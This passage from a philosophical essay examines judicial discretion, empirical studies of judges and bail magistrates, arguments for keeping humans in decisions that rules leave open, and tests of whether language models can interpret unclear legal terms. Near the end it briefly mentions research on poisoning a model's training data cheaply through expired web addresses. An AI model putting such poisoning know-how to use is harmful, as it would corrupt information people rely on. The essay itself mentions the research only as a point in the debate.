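Judges have training and experience that these volunteers mostly lacked. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges under an hour to decide an appeal. They adapted it from a real case at the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, so that the judges would be unlikely to know the law in advance. A general had supplied weapons and money to an allied armed group while knowing that it was killing civilians, and the trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The tribunal's statute made this an offence but did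 not define it. The only question on appeal was whether the help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes, in which case the general had to go free.

The experimenters randomly varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier decision that favoured the defence, and others one that favoured the prosecution. Neither was binding, because the remarks in the first were incidental and the second had different facts. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the bloodshed or a Serb who had said he was sorry more of his enemies had not died. His attitude after the war has no bearing on whether he aided the crimes. The law professors Spamann and Klöhn surveyed expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

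The *Online Appendix* to the study reproduces every judge's vote, which makes it possible to count the convictions that each group upheld:

| Defendant | Precedent for the defence | Precedent for the prosecution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regretful Croat | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 |
| Unrepentant Serb | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 |
| Total | 9 of 14 | 11 of 18 | 20 of 32 |

The judges upheld 64% of convictions when the precedent favoured the defence and 61% when it favoured the prosecution, so the precedent had no visible effect. The rate differed by 45 percentage points depending on who the defendant was. Three judges seem to have pressed the wrong button, because the reasons they gave support the opposite result. With their votes corrected, the difference between defendants is still about 40 points.

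The table also shows how much judges disagree. Eleven judges decided the same case, with the same regretful general, the same briefs and the same precedent for the prosecution, and they split four to seven. Two of them picked at random would disagree about half the time. The group is small and one judge gave no reasons, but differences between cases cannot explain the disagreement.

The judges' written reasons suggest how a precedent can fail to constrain them. Two judges with the same materials, both writing sound legal prose, treated the earlier decision differently. One acquitted the Croat because the decision "directs that the answer be yes" on specific direction, while the other dismissed the same passage as a side remark with no binding force. Spamann and Klöhn report that the reasons never mention the defendants' characters. The closest any judge came was to dismiss "whatever remorse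 he expresses after it was over".

This matters for answerability. Nearly all of the judges gave reasons when asked, but if the defendant's character affected their votes, as the experiment suggests, they left it out. They may have done so unknowingly, since people often do not know what influenced them. A claimant who gets a clear explanation from the benefits officer may still not learn why he sanctioned her.

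The size of the effect was very uncertain with so few judges, and a larger study found a much smaller effect. In *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) gave the case to 299 judges in seven countries, including most of the original Americans. Outside the United States, some judges received the tribunal's actual decision on the same facts, lightly disguised. Others received a later ruling in which a different panel of the tribunal had rejected that decision at length, so the tribunal's own judges had also disagreed about the question.

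The judges who saw the later ruling upheld the conviction only 6 percentage points more often than those who saw the decision it rejected. Judges upheld the unrepentant general's conviction 9 points more often than the other defendant's. Chance could explain either difference, though less easily the second. The study therefore gives only modest support to the idea that sympathy influences judges. Its main finding is that even a strong precedent had little effect on their decisions.

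Spamann and colleagues accept that law can constrain judges. American courts have followed the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, including courts that had previously decided the other way. In those cases, everyone agrees what the precedent means, and a higher court will reverse a judge who ignores it. Neither was true of the general's appeal. This fits Hart's account fairly well, since the law controls decisions in the core and much less outside it. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that judges outside the core are all working towards the same answer, although Dworkin could say that they are doing it badly.

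### Bail in Houston

An experiment with one unusual appeal cannot show how judges handle thousands of routine cases. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After an arrest for a more serious misdemeanour, a magistrate decides whether to require money or release the defendant on a promise to return. To require money, the magistrate needs "clear and convincing evidence" that the defendant may flee or endanger the public. This standard of proof does not specify how to weigh, for example, a previous arrest against a steady job.

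The data covered 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025 and 21 magistrates, who refused release without payment 82.5% of the time. The researchers tested whether a simple formula could reproduce each magistrate's decisions. They used decision trees, short sequences of yes-or-no questions such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has missed court before. For each magistrate, a program found all the small trees that fitted the decisions almost as well as the best one. The researchers called a case unexplainable if none of these trees reproduced the decision, and they set aside these cases, about 18% of the total. They then fitted a new tree, at most five questions deep, to each magistrate's remaining cases. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85% of those decisions.

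The researchers conclude that these magistrates generally behave like algorithms, but the result depends heavily on the cases they left out. Before they removed those cases, the best decision tree matched at least 85% of decisions for only 4 of the 21 magistrates. Removing them raised the match for one magistrate, Judge 4, from 66% to 92%. The researchers defend the removal with a sample of 100 unexplainable cases, all of which involved a form error, a charge in another county or details from the hearing that the court's data did not record.

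Removing form errors makes sense if the aim is to find out how magistrates think. That aim does not justify removing cases because of what came out at the hearing, where magistrates can exercise discretion. In one pair of cases, both defendants faced the same charge of assaulting a family member. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and had hit their three-month-old child. Only the first was granted release without payment, because the second assault was much worse. A formula that uses only the charge cannot distinguish these cases. It is fairer to conclude that simple rules reproduce a large share of routine bail decisions, and that many of the others depend on facts nobody entered in a database.

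The formulas also differed between magistrates. Age helped to predict the decisions of all 21. Whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most useful variables for 12 of them, although a variable can help to predict a decision without having influenced it. The trees for Judge 4 and Judge 9 gave opposite predictions in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger.

To measure consistency, the researchers compared pairs of cases with similar records. The same magistrate decided both cases the same way 76% of the time, and two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5% of defendants at random would agree about 71% of the time, so the 55% figure, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing, must depend on which cases and magistrates they paired. Unrecorded details lower both figures, so the gap between them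 is more informative than the 55% alone. It suggests that it matters a great deal which magistrate a defendant gets. Anyone who argues that such decisions need a human has to account for this variation between magistrates.

### Doubt as an excuse

Doubt can also be convenient. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang asked people to choose between receiving $6 while a stranger received $1, and receiving $5 each. About three quarters chose the equal split, which seems to show that most people care about fairness.

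In a second version, choosers saw only their own payments of $6 and $5. The stranger's payments might be $1 and $5, as before, or $5 and $1, which would make the $6 option better for both people. Choosers could click a button to find out for free, but almost half did not. When the stranger's payments were the same as in the first version, only 38% of choosers picked the equal split. Many people apparently did not mind treating the stranger unfairly as long as they didn't know they were doing it.

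Later experiments found the same pattern but made it harder to explain. Zachary Grossman found in 2014 that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose ignorance actively, so some of those who had not clicked may just have kept the default. In 2023 Linh Vu and colleagues combined experiments with more than 6,500 participants in total. About 40% avoided easily available information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information. People who chose to find out were also somewhat more generous than people who received the information automatically. We would expect this if selfish people are the ones who prefer not to know, but it doesn't show that all of them wanted an excuse.

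Emily Haisley and Roberto Weber (2010) tested ambiguity about odds, as in Ellsberg's urn. Participants could choose an unfair option that left a stranger's payment to a lottery. They chose it more often when they did not know the lottery's odds than when they knew the chance was one half, although the stranger's average payment was the same in both cases. They also overestimated what the stranger would get. People usually dislike unknown odds when their own money is at stake, but here the uncertainty allowed them to be optimistic about the stranger's payment.

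None of these experiments used a vague rule, so applying them to the officer takes some guesswork. The closest parallel is a fact he could easily check. He could ring the neighbour who took over from the claimant and ask what happened that morning. If he doesn't, he can tell himself that the claimant probably made it up. His ignorance would then be a poor excuse under the epistemic condition for blame, since he could have avoided it with one telephone call. The vagueness of "good cause" might similarly let him settle on the reading that allows him to close the file and sincerely believe that it is the natural one.

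### Text, purpose or neither

Lawyers generally stick closer to the text of a rule than other people do. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports a survey in 15 countries and further experiments, with 5,794 participants in total. Most people gave a rule's letter more weight than its spirit, though how much more varied widely between countries. Legal experts were more willing than laypeople to set aside their moral views of what someone had done. One experiment suggests that people might develop a habit of reading rules literally because it helps them coordinate, since they can all see a rule's words but often disagree about its purpose. In that experiment, pairs of players who could not communicate read rules more literally when they had an incentive to give the same verdict.

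This seems to conflict with the experiments on judges because the tasks were different. A survey that compares a rule's letter with its spirit needs a rule whose wording gives an answer. The statute in the war crimes appeal did not define aiding and abetting, so both sides could accept every word of it, and textualism gave the judges little help.

Legal training alone does not explain how the judges behaved either. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools in the same experiment. The students followed the law rather than their sympathies, and the judges did the opposite. One possible explanation, which the comparison does not test, is that the students treated the case as an exam with a correct answer, whereas judges know from experience how easily they can distinguish a precedent.

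Judges also don't simply follow their sympathies whenever the law is weak. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and varied the applicable law, whether it was a precise rule or a looser standard, and which party was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions or that rules constrained them more than standards did, and no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions. The experiment doesn't identify what else explains them.

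A rule's purpose is the hardest influence on decisions to detect. The clearest evidence for it comes from ordinary people judging whether someone broke a rule, especially when nobody asks them about blame separately. Judges also cite purpose in their written reasons. In the war crimes case, one warned that a broad reading would make waging war a crime in itself. But the same considerations appeared in the briefs, and reasons written after a decision are weak evidence of what produced it.

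The benefits officer is probably most like the Houston magistrates. Both apply a vague standard to a stream of similar files, with little time for each. If he resembles them, he has developed a rule of his own that stays fairly steady from week to week, but it is not in the regulations and the officer at the next desk does not share it.

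## Must a human make the decisions that rules leave open?

If a sanction depends on which officer opens the file, a department might well wonder why a person should decide at all. The best-known answer, from a 1979 IBM slide, is that a computer must never make a management decision because "A computer can never be held accountable". The slide's origin is uncertain. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, reports that IBM's archivists could not find it, that someone apparently first posted a picture of it online in 2017, and that a flood destroyed the original two years later. Bonderud (2025) quotes the line on IBM's own website, in *AI decision-making*, and attributes it to an "IBM Training Manual".

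Whoever wrote it, the inference is incomplete. It needs a further premise:

1. Nobody can hold a computer accountable.
2. Only someone whom others can hold accountable may make a management decision.
3. Therefore a computer must not make a management decision.

The slide omits step 2, which is too strong as stated. Many warehouses let software reorder stock, and nobody minds that the software can't be held accountable for a late delivery of printer paper, because the manager can be. The benefits department could likewise let its software impose sanctions and announce that the director will take the blame for every wrong one. The director would then be accountable, although no human had decided any claimant's case. To rule this out, a defender of the slide has to explain why the person accountable for a decision should also be the one who made it.

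### Someone who made the judgement

The best explanation concerns unsettled cases. If the regulations plainly required a sanction, the officer could point to them, and the claimant's quarrel would be with the legislators. But they allow either outcome, so something else has to determine it, such as the view that treating absentees alike matters more than sparing a daughter who did her best. The argument is then:

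1. In an unsettled case the rules permit more than one outcome, and a value judgement selects one of them.
2. People who bear the cost of an authority's value judgement have a claim to hear it defended by someone who made it.
3. No present machine can make such a judgement and answer for it.
4. Therefore a human must make it.

The director cannot satisfy step 2. She can explain why the department bought the software and how often it agrees with experienced officers, but not why the father's fall didn't count, because she never considered it. The officers whose past decisions trained the software were making value judgements about other people.

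She could try to make the judgement in advance by announcing that caring for a relative is never good cause and having the software apply this policy. That would settle the cases the policy covers, and she could defend the policy to anyone who asked. But as Hart argued about legislators, she can't foresee every combination of facts. Some claimant will have stayed with a neighbour's child, and the software will either extend the policy to her or not, without anyone having chosen which.

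Step 2 is the doubtful premise. A well-briefed spokesman might defend a decision better than the official who made it. But an official who has to defend her own judgement may find that it was wrong and change it, whereas the spokesman's job is to win the argument. This supports human review afterwards almost as well as it supports having a human make the original decision. A review comes late, though, for someone who has already missed a rent payment, and it doesn't help people who never ask for one.

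### Individual justice

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues for human decision-makers on the grounds of individual justice, the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can do this. The benefits software cannot, because it has only earlier cases to work from.

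In *Beyond "Fairness"*, Sabera makes a similar argument about COMPAS and other predictive tools in criminal justice, appealing to a right to be treated as an individual and to the theory that the state may punish only people who deserve it, and no more than they deserve. If a judge adds a year to a sentence because people with similar records reoffended, the judge is punishing the defendant partly for what other people did.

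Human officials generalise too, however. An officer who accepts only excuses with a hospital letter is applying a crude statistical rule. Machines also no longer have to reduce a person to a row of variables. A language model can read the claimant's whole letter and may notice that her father is deaf and couldn't have telephoned for help. So individual justice is a good argument against software that scores a fixed list of facts, but a weaker one against machines in general. Binns also points out that when an office combines people and software, individual justice becomes unequal if human judgement reaches only some of the cases. For example, officers might look closely at the files of claimants who write good letters and leave everyone else to the software's generalisations.

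### Bearing the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that something is missing when a machine makes a decision, even if it reaches the same conclusion as human experts. Her main examples are judges and doctors, who already have duties to the particular defendant or patient. She thinks a defendant facing life in prison deserves a judge who understands what the sentence will do to the defendant's life, endorses the sentence and delivers it. She calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision. It is part of what Stephen Darwall named recognition respect, which people are entitled to because they are moral agents. A judge who only reads out a machine's sentence does not show this respect, and neither would a court that sent every defendant to the same unbiased machine, even though it would treat them all alike.

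Susienka distinguishes this loss from a responsibility gap because it does not depend on anyone's mistake. Her argument is therefore the most direct reply to the director, who promised to take the blame for errors. Even if the sanction was the right decision and there is no error to take the blame for, on Susienka's view the department still wronged the claimant, because nobody considered what four weeks without money would mean for her.

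Susienka also thinks that people lose something by handing over such decisions. A judge who has to impose a harsh penalty in person may begin to question the law behind it. If courts automate the penalty, judges have fewer occasions for such doubts, and citizens gradually stop seeing the law as their responsibility.

However, a human decider guarantees none of this. An officer with forty files may sign the decision without giving the claimant any recognition. Susienka could answer that the officer should have fewer files, but then her argument supports a right to an attentive human, which costs much more to provide than a right to a human. She also makes large concessions. She accepts that people who have suffered from biased courts may prefer an AI judge, and does not want to stop them. She allows that a machine could be the best option overall, for instance when the alternative is a long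 delay.

Susienka concludes only that there is a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones. She cites Huq (2020) as an advocate of such a right, but Huq criticizes it in *A Right to a Human Decision*. European data protection law has adopted a version of the right, and Huq complains that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. Huq finds no general justification for it and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Someone who cares mostly about outcomes should probably agree with Huq. Susienka's argument is for people who think a correct decision can still be disrespectful.

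### Commitment

The philosopher Ruth Chang bases her case for involving humans on choices in which neither option is better. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) considers someone choosing between careers in law and philosophy. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. Often the higher salary doesn't make law better, so neither career is better than the other, but they aren't equally good either. Chang calls them "on a par", meaning that they are very different but in the same neighbourhood of value.

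When options are on a par, the reasons for each do not settle which to choose. A person can then commit to one, for example to philosophy for its intellectual excitement, and Ruth Chang holds that this commitment creates a new reason to choose it. According to Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, she thinks machines cannot exercise this power for us.

The officer might face such a choice between equal treatment and mercy. If he commits himself to sparing carers, the decision expresses his own values. But Chang's examples are mostly about people's own lives, whereas somebody else would bear the consequences of the officer's commitment. She also says that a commitment need not bind anyone in future, and that a person can drop it the next moment. That is tolerable in a love affair, but it is alarming in a benefits office because the officer could spare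 one carer and not the next. A public commitment by the whole department, applied to later carers too, would serve the claimant better, although it would be close to a rule.

Chang's view does not require a human for every decision that rules leave open. In *Human in the Loop!*, she says that if an option is doubtful only because a concept is vague, the decider may sharpen the concept arbitrarily, and a machine could flip a coin. So a conflict between values would call for a human, but the vagueness of "good cause" alone would not. She does not want to ban machines from deciding, but she wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices and refer them to people. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that present AI agents cannot do this, because agents that work by optimising several objectives are structurally unable to identify options with no common measure.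 If Wang is right, the benefits software would rank the two outcomes, and the officer would never learn that the choice was hard.

### Deciders with something at stake

Other writers want the decider to be someone who could suffer from such a decision. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy the people who judge should also be open to judgement. Jurors know they could one day be on trial, and this makes the verdict a form of self-rule. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. They expect arguments based on superior human skill to fail as machines improve, and they designed this one to hold even then. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that exchangeable roles make mercy easier, and that nobody could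 automate mercy even in principle.

This account fits juries much better than benefits offices, since a senior official may be in no real danger of needing benefits. And if the purpose of exchangeable roles is to make decision-makers humble or merciful, other methods might also work, such as having former claimants write the policy that a machine applies. Juries also show that vulnerability and answerability are separate, since jurors in English and American courts normally give no reasons for their verdicts.

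In medicine, the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that doctors must not hand certain responsibilities to AI. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their commentary of October 2026. They accept that AI already matches or exceeds doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but they argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Many patients differ from the people in clinical trials or have different goals. Departing from the technically correct answer is therefore often good medicine, they write, and "someone must answer for that deviation". They think a doctor who must answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

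That is plausible, but a doctor who fears a complaint may order tests that protect the doctor more than the patient. Their most useful point is that a clinician's accountability is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in how it turns out. An officer who signs recommendations without reading them fails that condition, even if he is sure to take the blame.

### Wisdom or competence

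This disagreement dates back to at least the 1970s. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot, and was disturbed when users thought it was intelligent. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which discusses his 1976 book of the same name, says he distinguished deciding, which is a calculation and can be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgement. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and may even get some right, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concludes that since we do not now know how to make computers wise, we should not now give them tasks that demand wisdom. The word "now" leaves room for a wise computer later, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the bases would always be unacceptable.

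Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, treated this largely as a question of competence, to be tested by experience. He distinguished decisions with clear standards from decisions with fuzzy ones. Someone who regularly picks winning horses is good at it, even if he can't explain how. But nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, so we have to judge the professor by the justifications for them. Moor thought computers could provide justifications too. MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections, used more than 200 rules and could show how it reached a conclusion. In a preliminary test, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

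Moor and the defenders of human deciders agree that justifications matter in unsettled cases, because the standards there are fuzzy. But Moor treats a justification as evidence that the decider is competent, which other evidence could in principle replace. According to the argument from value judgements, the claimant has a right to a justification no matter how competent the decider has proved to be. This is the main disagreement, and testing a machine's performance cannot resolve it.

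Moor thought that more than competence mattered. Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985* (2020) quotes him as saying we should ask how a computer has demonstrated its competence and why, given our basic goals and values, it is better than a human in the situation at hand. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Johnson (2025) reports his conclusion that computers should never choose human values and goals. She objects that this restriction is impossible to keep because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. The benefits case supports her. Ministers may choose the system's goals, but software that recommends a sanction for this claimant has in effect given family care a low weight. If Johnson is right, Moor's exception covers most unsettled cases, and his position is in practice much closer to Weizenbaum's than it appears.

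### The objection from inconsistency

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collect evidence that professionals who judge the same case often disagree widely. In one study, 208 American federal judges read the same 16 invented cases and unanimously chose prison in only three. The mean sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by nearly four years on average. The judges and magistrates described earlier were no more consistent with one another. A right to a human decision therefore seems to be a right to a decision that depends on which judge the defendant happens to get.

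Kahneman and his co-authors divide error into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is how widely the errors spread around that average. One needs to know the correct answer to measure bias, but not to measure noise. Someone looking at the back of a shooting target, for example, can see that the shots are scattered without knowing where the bullseye is. This makes inconsistency a particularly good objection in unsettled cases, where nobody can establish the correct answer.

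A defender of human deciders can point out that removing noise does not remove bias. Software that refused every carer would be consistent but still biased. The law professors Re and Solow-Niederman predict that AI judges would encourage a shift from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgement, towards "codified justice". People might then stop noticing what consistent decisions leave out.

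The better reply is that people can reduce noise themselves. *Noise* recommends that several people judge a case independently and combine their answers. The benefits officers could decide the same ten files each month, argue about the differences and publish the guidelines they agree on. This takes time, and each guideline leaves them less freedom to treat a case on its own merits, so individual justice and consistency do compete. Even without guidelines, having to answer for his decisions puts some pressure on an officer to be consistent. If a claimant shows him that a colleague excused a similar absence, the officer has to explain the difference or change his mind.

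### The objection from accuracy

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could improve on bail judges' decisions. They used records of about 758,000 defendants in New York City, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The judges released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm rated in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released then missed court.

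The researchers estimated that if the algorithm had chosen whom to jail, the city could have jailed the same number of people with 24.7% fewer missed appearances, or 41.9% fewer people with no more missed appearances. These figures depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which the researchers based on similar defendants whom judges had released. They also built a model that imitated the judges, and it outperformed them. Whatever the judges noticed in court seems to have made their predictions worse, which counts against the idea that judges gain much from seeing the defendant.

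The result damages the argument about unsettled cases less than it first appears to. New York had fixed the aim, and whether a defendant returns to court is a clear standard in Moor's sense. The law left open how many people to jail to prevent one missed appearance. The algorithm's two best results imply different answers, and neither is more accurate, so someone has to choose between them.

Few real decisions are purely value judgements. Bail and medical decisions also involve prediction. If judges insist on making the predictions too, they will jail some defendants who would have returned to court, and those defendants may take little comfort in having had a human decide. The argument for human deciders therefore supports leaving the value judgement to humans, but it gives little reason to leave the prediction to them as well.

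### The objection from hidden reasons

The claimant is supposed to get someone who can defend the judgement, but people often don't know why they judged as they did. Moor used this point against those who think that decisions must be conscious. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned the pair's position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. The federal judges who never mentioned the general's character may also have been influenced by it without knowing. If the officer made up his explanation afterwards, he seems no more transparent than the software.

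Cox (2026) partly supports this conclusion. The paper gives new reasons to doubt that explanations are a reason to prefer human deciders, but also to doubt that machines should take over because they decide better.

One reply is that defending a decision is different from reporting what caused it. If the officer says he refused because the claimant had no evidence, she can produce the neighbour, and he then has to accept her excuse or find another reason. She can also hold him to his answer next time. She can do both even if he actually refused out of irritation. The reply succeeds only if he would change the decision when his reason is refuted. If he finds another reason every time, the claimant has learned nothing and has no way to win. Written reasons and appeals make it harder for him to keep doing that, so part of what she needs comes from the institution rather than from the officer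 being human.

### How much advice a decider may take

Even if the claimant has a right to a human decision, that right doesn't by itself require the officer to decide alone. Chang observes that judges and loan officers may treat a machine's output as settling the matter, ignore it, or do something in between. In each case a human has made the decision, at least formally.

The arguments for human deciders rule out an officer who signs without reading. Susienka says that the official has to endorse the decision for this particular person, aware of what it means for that person's life, and she doubts that the power to override the machine is enough, because overseers come under pressure to conform. Parsons and Rodman require a doctor who still reasons. But suppose the officer reads the file, sees the recommendation, thinks about it for ten minutes and is persuaded. Or suppose a language model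 drafts an explanation of why a father's fall is not good cause, and the officer agrees with every sentence. If a senior colleague had persuaded him, most people would say that he had made up his own mind. None of these arguments settles whether he may rely as heavily on a machine, and that depends partly on whether a machine can contribute anything useful about what "good cause" means.

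## Can an automated advisor say what an unclear rule requires?

Suppose the benefits office lets its officers consult a language model, and the officer asks whether caring for a father after a fall is "good cause" for missing an interview. If the model answers "probably", the answer might be a prediction that most tribunals would excuse the claimant, a report that most English speakers would call this a good reason, or a recommendation to prefer the generous reading to the strict one, although the regulations permit both. The officer could check a prediction against later rulings, and a report against a survey of English speakers. It is much less clear what would show that the recommended reading was better.

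### The trampoline case

The best-known argument for asking a model what a legal term means comes from a dispute over a trampoline. James Snell, a contractor, installed one at ground level in a garden, with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden edge. A child was injured on it, and Snell wanted his insurer to cover the claim. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the word. The Eleventh Circuit (2024), a US federal appeals court, ruled against him, and Judge Kevin Newsom wrote a separate opinion on how he had tried to work out what "landscaping" means.

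Newsom believes courts should give words their ordinary meaning, so he started with dictionaries. One limited landscaping to changing the plants, which would exclude a garden path. Others required a decorative aim, but Newsom had once regraded his own yard for practical reasons and considered that landscaping. Photographs of the trampoline did not look like landscaping to him, but he could not say why.

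One of Judge Newsom's clerks then asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" It answered that landscaping is altering the visible features of land for "aesthetic or practical purposes", and gave trees, paths, fences and water features as examples. Asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, it answered that it can be. *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (Losey, 2024) reprints the whole opinion, including the answers from Google's Bard. Bard answered that installing the trampoline was landscaping on a broad definition but not on a narrower one about plants, and ended with "There is no right or wrong answer." Newsom took both models' answers to mean that the work might be landscaping. The court never had to decide whether it was, because Snell had said in his insurance application that he did not build playground equipment,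 and Alabama law made the application part of the policy.

Newsom mainly argued that models can predict how ordinary people use a word because they learn from hundreds of billions of words, in everything from novels to comment threads. Judges have no time to survey the public in every case, but they can question a model for almost nothing and publish the answers. He wanted judges to use models alongside dictionaries, try several wordings and several models, and report the range of results. He also decided that his question about the trampoline had probably been a mistake. He thought models were best at explaining how people use a word, and that judges should not ask them to apply the word to the facts.

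American judges had little official guidance on any of this. Newsom cites Chief Justice John Roberts's annual report for 2023, which says that using AI calls for "caution and humility" and that grey areas will always require human judgement. That advice doesn't tell a judge which questions to ask. In August 2026, Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* was still examining whether courts can use models in this way.

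### Does a model know how people use a word?

The linguist Brandon Waldon and several co-authors objected in 2025 that training data is not a good sample of ordinary language. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) explains a related worry, that a model asked for a meaning probably imitates what people have written about the word, such as dictionary entries, instead of working out how people use it. ChatGPT's answer to Newsom fits this suspicion. Snell's lawyers had already quoted Wikipedia's definition, "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land", and ChatGPT's was nearly the same, so Newsom's query may have been little different from consulting another dictionary.

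Purushothama and colleagues used 138 invented insurance disputes to test whether models give the same answers as ordinary people. In one, an accident damages the satellite navigation device in Steve's car, and his policy covers car "accessories". In an earlier study, 1,338 Americans had said whether such policies covered the loss. Purushothama's team put the same disputes to 15 models and worded each question in nine ways. Some changes were trivial, such as ending with "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". In other versions, the model had to say whether it disagreed that the policyholder was *not* covered.

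Small changes in the question could produce very different conclusions. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with people's, and only for some models and wordings. A lawyer could try several wordings and show the court the one that helped the client. Publishing the questions, as Newsom advises, is a partial remedy that works only if the other side runs its own versions.

The experiment tested GPT-4 and fourteen models that anyone can download, all of which have since been replaced by stronger ones. The researchers scored each model by the probability it gave to "yes" or "no" as the first word of its answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) finds that scoring methods of this kind cause much of the apparent sensitivity to wording, because they can miss correct answers that are phrased differently. Purushothama and colleagues did compare their method with reading the answers by hand, and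 judged theirs more reliable. Waldon was one of those colleagues, so their study is not fully independent of his earlier critique.

The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested fewer disputes in much greater depth. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he took five contract questions from scholars who favour using models and had each reworded 2,000 times. The answers changed considerably with the wording, regardless of which model he used or how he processed its output.

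Newer models may have the same weakness when a question has no clear standard. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models that grade other texts. On questions of fact, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.99 out of 1 for consistency when the prompt stayed the same and 0.96 when the wording changed. When it judged how coherent a text was, rewording the prompt lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.74. None of this involved law, but judging "good cause" is more like judging coherence than answering a question of fact, so an officer would be wise to ask more than once and in different words.

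Newsom also found it almost inconceivable that anyone could tamper with the training data by adding enough text to matter. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* was more worried. She cited research by Google staff suggesting that spending $60 on expired web addresses could be enough to plant a false fact in a model's output. Changing the meaning of a common word is presumably harder than planting one fact, so Newsom may still be right about "landscaping".

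Even a perfect report of how people use a word would leave many cases unsettled. If half the public would call the trampoline "landscaping" and half would not, an accurate model would show an even split. Competent speakers often disagree about the cases Hart calls doubtful, and a split result would confirm that such a case is doubtful without deciding it.

### Does a model decide as judges do?

A model might still help by predicting how judges would rule. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the war crimes appeal in which the general's character seemed to influence federal judges but the precedent had no visible effect on them. The trial judgment, at about 164,000 words, was too long for the model to process alongside the other material, so the model first summarised the judgment and the precedent. It then decided each of the four versions of the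 case 25 times.

GPT-4o upheld 49 of 50 convictions when the precedent favoured the prosecution, and about three quarters when it favoured the defence. The general's remorse made no significant difference. The model therefore behaved more like the law students in the same experiment than like the judges. Posner and Saran (2025) reported in an earlier version of their paper that changing the model's instructions did not make it decide more like a judge. They suspect that models learn an official account in which judges simply follow the law, because published opinions rarely mention anything else.

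If so, the model would have been a poor guide to what the judges did. When the precedent favored the prosecution, the model upheld the regretful general's conviction all 25 times, but only about 40% of the judges did. It also doesn't follow that the model was the better lawyer. Posner and Saran acknowledge that neither precedent was binding, so each judge also had to decide how much weight to give it.

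Judges also use discretion in sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced two fictional offenders, one for rape and one for violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. The researchers measured accuracy by how close a model came to the judges' average sentence, so a model could score well even if the judges as a group were too harsh.

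### Rules and standards

The most direct evidence about newer models comes from *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which uses Klerman and Spamann's car accident case. In the case, a driver has badly injured his passenger, a friend. Her pain, disfigurement and similar losses come to $750,000. Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000, while Nebraska law has no limit. The accident happened in one state and both friends lived in the other, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

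In some versions the judge sits in Wyoming, where a rule requires judges to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In others the judge sits in South Dakota, where a standard requires them to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann treated the law of the friends' home state as the correct answer in South Dakota, because the state's highest court had twice applied the law of the state where both parties lived.

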